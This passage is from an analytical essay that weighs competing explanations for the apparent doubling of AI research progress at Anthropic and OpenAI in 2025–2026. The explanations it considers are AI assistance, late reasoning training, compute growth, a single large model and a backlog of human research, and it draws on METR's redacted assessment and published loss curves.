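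A graph of AECI scores can't establish the 80%, because every row with the same pace fits the same graph. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted parts of the report. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.) Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the team traced improvements to AI and how far it relied on residual attribution, which means ruling out other causes and crediting AI with the rest.

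In the public version, some interviewees cited factors other than AI. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers it quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

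Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the public case is weaker than the private one. That is probably right about the strength of the evidence, but METR also states that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. An independent team's judgement counts for more than a company's account of itself, but outsiders can't rerun this analysis the way Renault and colleagues reran the one in the study of preprints.

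### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure, writing in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

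The two organisations measured slightly different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August figure as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which is uplift. The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it includes every cause of the change. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, uplift in the pace of progress is about 1.6 times, which is consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2". The public wording was therefore defensible, but it left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

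The difference matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that meeting it requires that overall progress in capabilities be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads the assessment as evidence that the company already has. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. The condition about the cause is easier to meet, since "plausibly attributable" requires much less than proof of an 80% share.

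METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but found its evidence inadequate. In that report, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all the research itself.

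### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, offers another explanation for the acceleration that does not require AI to have helped the researchers. The industry's best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The models learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

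When nostalgebraist separated the scores by company, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration about a year later may therefore have had the same cause, large-scale reasoning training.

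Evidence from OpenAI's models supports this account of 2024. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). At 15 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken Anthropic about a year and a half. A new training method can evidently raise the index a lot without AI doing the research.

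Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the earlier break more formally in April. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete half the time, an index of mathematical benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Judging curves by their predictions gives less advantage to a curve that merely fits the noise.

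Three of the four measures had accelerated. Overall, the data were best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then a slope two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Companies may not have aimed their RL training at its unusual format, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The test could also easily have missed a change in trend, because the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

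These results make a break around the arrival of reasoning models quite credible. They don't show that reasoning training caused it, because companies also began using much more compute for each answer in the same few months. For any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as a break, so Epoch AI could not determine the shape of the acceleration. We might expect a gradual speed-up if AI were helping more each year. Epoch AI also compared models across the industry, so its tests don't show whether Anthropic's later break had the same cause as OpenAI's.

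nostalgebraist's reading has some difficulties. Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break in its index. The explanation therefore needs Anthropic to have scaled up the training only some months later. The similar size of the two breaks is also weak evidence of a shared cause, since the estimate for Anthropic alone could be anything from 1.5 to 2.8.

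Nostalgebraist and METR both allow that something other than AI assistance may have sped up progress in late 2025, but they disagree about what is keeping it fast a year later. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress stayed roughly linear at its new, steeper slope after 2024. If a new training method can sustain faster progress like that, a full year of fast progress at Anthropic does not require help from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. He argues that RL made progress easier for the same amount of research, but that most of the acceleration may still come from AI adding to the research effort.

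The timing is also evidence against AI having caused the initial break. Anthropic built its late-2025 models with help from the AI it had in the preceding months. METR's first trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's researchers may have had better tools and used them more effectively, but it is hard to see how AI could have almost doubled the company's pace so soon.

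### One jump or a lasting change of slope

The acceleration could also come from a single unusually strong model. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one very large model adds an extra 7. The index rises by 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the old pace, and by 15 again the next. An analyst whose data end with the 22-point year may fit a steeper line to it and mistake a one-time jump for a lasting acceleration.

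Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026, could be such a case. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7, a later and weaker model, only 1 point above. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that Mythos Preview may have had more training compute than the trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again as compute returned to trend.

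The case against a single jump depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in slope, could fit the public models alone. But the internal models kept improving quickly after Mythos, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. In the invented example, a single jump would have meant that later models returned to 15 points a year.

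A jump could still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay agrees that the data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the factor is 1.69. These fits are informal, and allowing a jump as well as a change of slope will always bring the line closer to the points. There are too few models, and the margins of error are too wide, to tell whether progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9 or jumped and also accelerated by a factor of about 1.6.

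### Compute for training and compute for experiments

In a passage that dprkay quotes, METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. The index normally rises along a roughly straight line while training compute multiplies by a similar factor each year, so the old trend already includes a steady increase in compute. Compute could bend the line upwards only by growing faster than before, and METR had internal figures to check whether it had. This finding does not rule out that one model, such as Mythos Preview, used more compute than usual.

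Companies also use compute for research. Better algorithms get more from the same training compute, but researchers need compute to find them, because they have to test their ideas.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in experiment compute accounts for much of what METR credits to AI. It uses a model in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI. To double progress without more compute, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5). If experiment compute also doubles, labour only has to double, and it accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half after allowing for the growth in experiment compute.

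The argument is a useful correction, because faster growth in experiment compute could speed up progress even if training compute stayed on trend. How much to subtract from AI's share is less clear. Tadepalli expects a company to buy more experiment compute when AI makes its researchers faster, so some of the extra compute would be an indirect effect of AI. Someone asking what Anthropic would have achieved had AI never become useful for research might count that part in AI's share, but a regulator considering a limit on experiment compute would need to separate it from AI's direct effect.

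Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to the labour it would require. Training compute also contributes to progress, so if it stays on its old trend, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour rises, it must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from internal models.

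That agreement offers limited reassurance, because staff are poor judges of their own uplift. Kwa's best guess from Anthropic's merged code was an uplift of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. If we run Cotra's calculation forwards from that figure, algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast (√2.5 ≈ 1.6) and overall progress is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Late in 2025, code per person was just 2.5 times its old level, which Kwa's formula converts to an uplift of 1.6. That implies overall progress 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Either AI's help grew very quickly during 2026, or much of the acceleration over the year had other causes. This rough calculation is consistent with the view that AI was not the main cause at the start.

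OpenAI might serve as a comparison, since its researchers also use agents heavily. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI had almost doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's records should show something similar. They show a roughly tenfold rise in the use of coding tools since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is a reason to doubt that AI use measures progress. It doesn't refute an acceleration, because compute limits how many experiments researchers can run, and AI could help them choose better ones.

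### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A few days after those records appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released data on a measure where the company had clearly accelerated. The data gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

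Here loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. A fall of 0.022 reduces perplexity by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 reduces it by about 14%. Under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and their training data grow, we would expect progress to slow instead.

The ratio of seven depends on how slow progress was before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mostly through reasoning and other later stages of training. A company that has neglected pretraining for a while can make rapid progress when it resumes that work.

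*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for OpenAI's faster progress that does not rely on AI assistance. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used computing power that it previously could not use well. The five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 would have left time for another very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, but thinks anyone crediting AI assistance has to show that it explains the progress better.

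On the fitted lines, loss fell by 0.044 in the two years before February 2026 and by 0.117 in the nine months after. Averaged over the whole period, the decline is about 0.059 a year, less than half the recent rate. If gw is right, the slow and fast periods are parts of the same delayed progress, and the ratio of their rates is a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

The backlog explanation fits both the long flat period and the sudden fall, while AI assistance explains only the fall. Both could be true, since agents could have helped fix the old problems or write the code for ideas that people had in 2024. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing. That suggests he does not regard the progress of 2026 as the burst.

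Part of the break might also come from a change in how loss is measured. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 30 tokens under the old system and 25 under the new one. A model with a loss of 0.20 per token before and 0.24 after predicts the passage equally well (both total 6.0), even though its loss per token is higher. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the switch. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer on average, the switch hides some early progress and makes the later acceleration look too large. The switch came long before February 2026, so it could not have caused the recent fall. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code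 is small.

Even a steady trend in efficiency can have several causes. Patel and Han split past efficiency gains into a factor of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from models. The combined gain is a factor of about 44, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. A sudden improvement in either could steepen the combined trend. AI could contribute to both, for instance by writing training data or testing changes to a model's design, so knowing which one improved would not show whether AI was responsible.

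### Why loss and capability indexes disagree

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss has fallen over time at both companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

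Loss and capability diverge mainly because companies measure loss before RL begins. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards about solving problems and writing code. An index such as the ECI includes those gains, along with any tuning to the benchmarks. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have very different ECI scores but almost the same loss.

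This disagreement helps distinguish the possible causes. If reasoning training alone explains Anthropic's faster progress, its capability scores should start rising faster in late 2025 while its loss stays on the old trend. If AI is speeding up research in general, pretraining should eventually improve faster too. But gw's account also predicts faster pretraining progress at OpenAI, so a change in the loss trend would suggest that reasoning training isn't the only cause, but wouldn't establish that AI is the other.

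OpenAI's trends have now broken twice, in its models' capability scores in 2024 and in their loss in 2026. Neither break is a good baseline for judging how much AI has accelerated research, because the first came before useful coding agents and the second followed two years of stalled pretraining.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Each explanation makes predictions about data that the companies have or could collect.

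| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training came late to Anthropic | AECI bends when Anthropic scales up RL, and pretraining loss does not |
| One unusually large model | Growth returns to the old pace once models return to the usual size |
| More compute for experiments | Progress follows experiment compute, including on projects that use little AI |
| A backlog of human research | Most of the ideas in the new models are old, and the fall in loss slows once they are used up |
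| AI assistance | Projects with better AI find more improvements for the same staff and compute |

The most informative record would list the improvements that went into each model since 2024, with the date of each idea, the date of its first successful test, the gain, the compute it took and what AI did. If most of the gain at OpenAI came from ideas that people had before 2025, gw's explanation would be much stronger. The list would also need to include failed ideas, since AI might produce many more suggestions without raising the number that work.

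A company could also run a trial in which it randomly assigns research projects to either its newest model or an older one, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, and gives both groups the same compute. This would measure what the newer model adds to a project rather than what AI adds to the whole company, but calculations such as Cotra's could then use a measured gain in labour instead of a staff estimate.

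Companies could publish some of this without giving away their methods. Anthropic could report its training compute, experiment compute and research headcount as multiples of their 2024 levels, and the date each began to grow faster. Outsiders could then check Tadepalli's argument by seeing whether compute or hiring changed before AECI did. The date Anthropic first used RL on a large scale would let them check nostalgebraist's argument.

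Waiting for more data will only partly settle whether AI is speeding up progress. If the pace stays at twice the old one, reasoning training could have permanently raised it, or AI could be compensating for improvements becoming harder to find. A return to the old pace would count against AI assistance, unless compute or staff had also stopped growing. If progress keeps accelerating while compute and headcount follow their old growth trends and no new training method explains it, the acceleration would be much harder to attribute to anything but AI.
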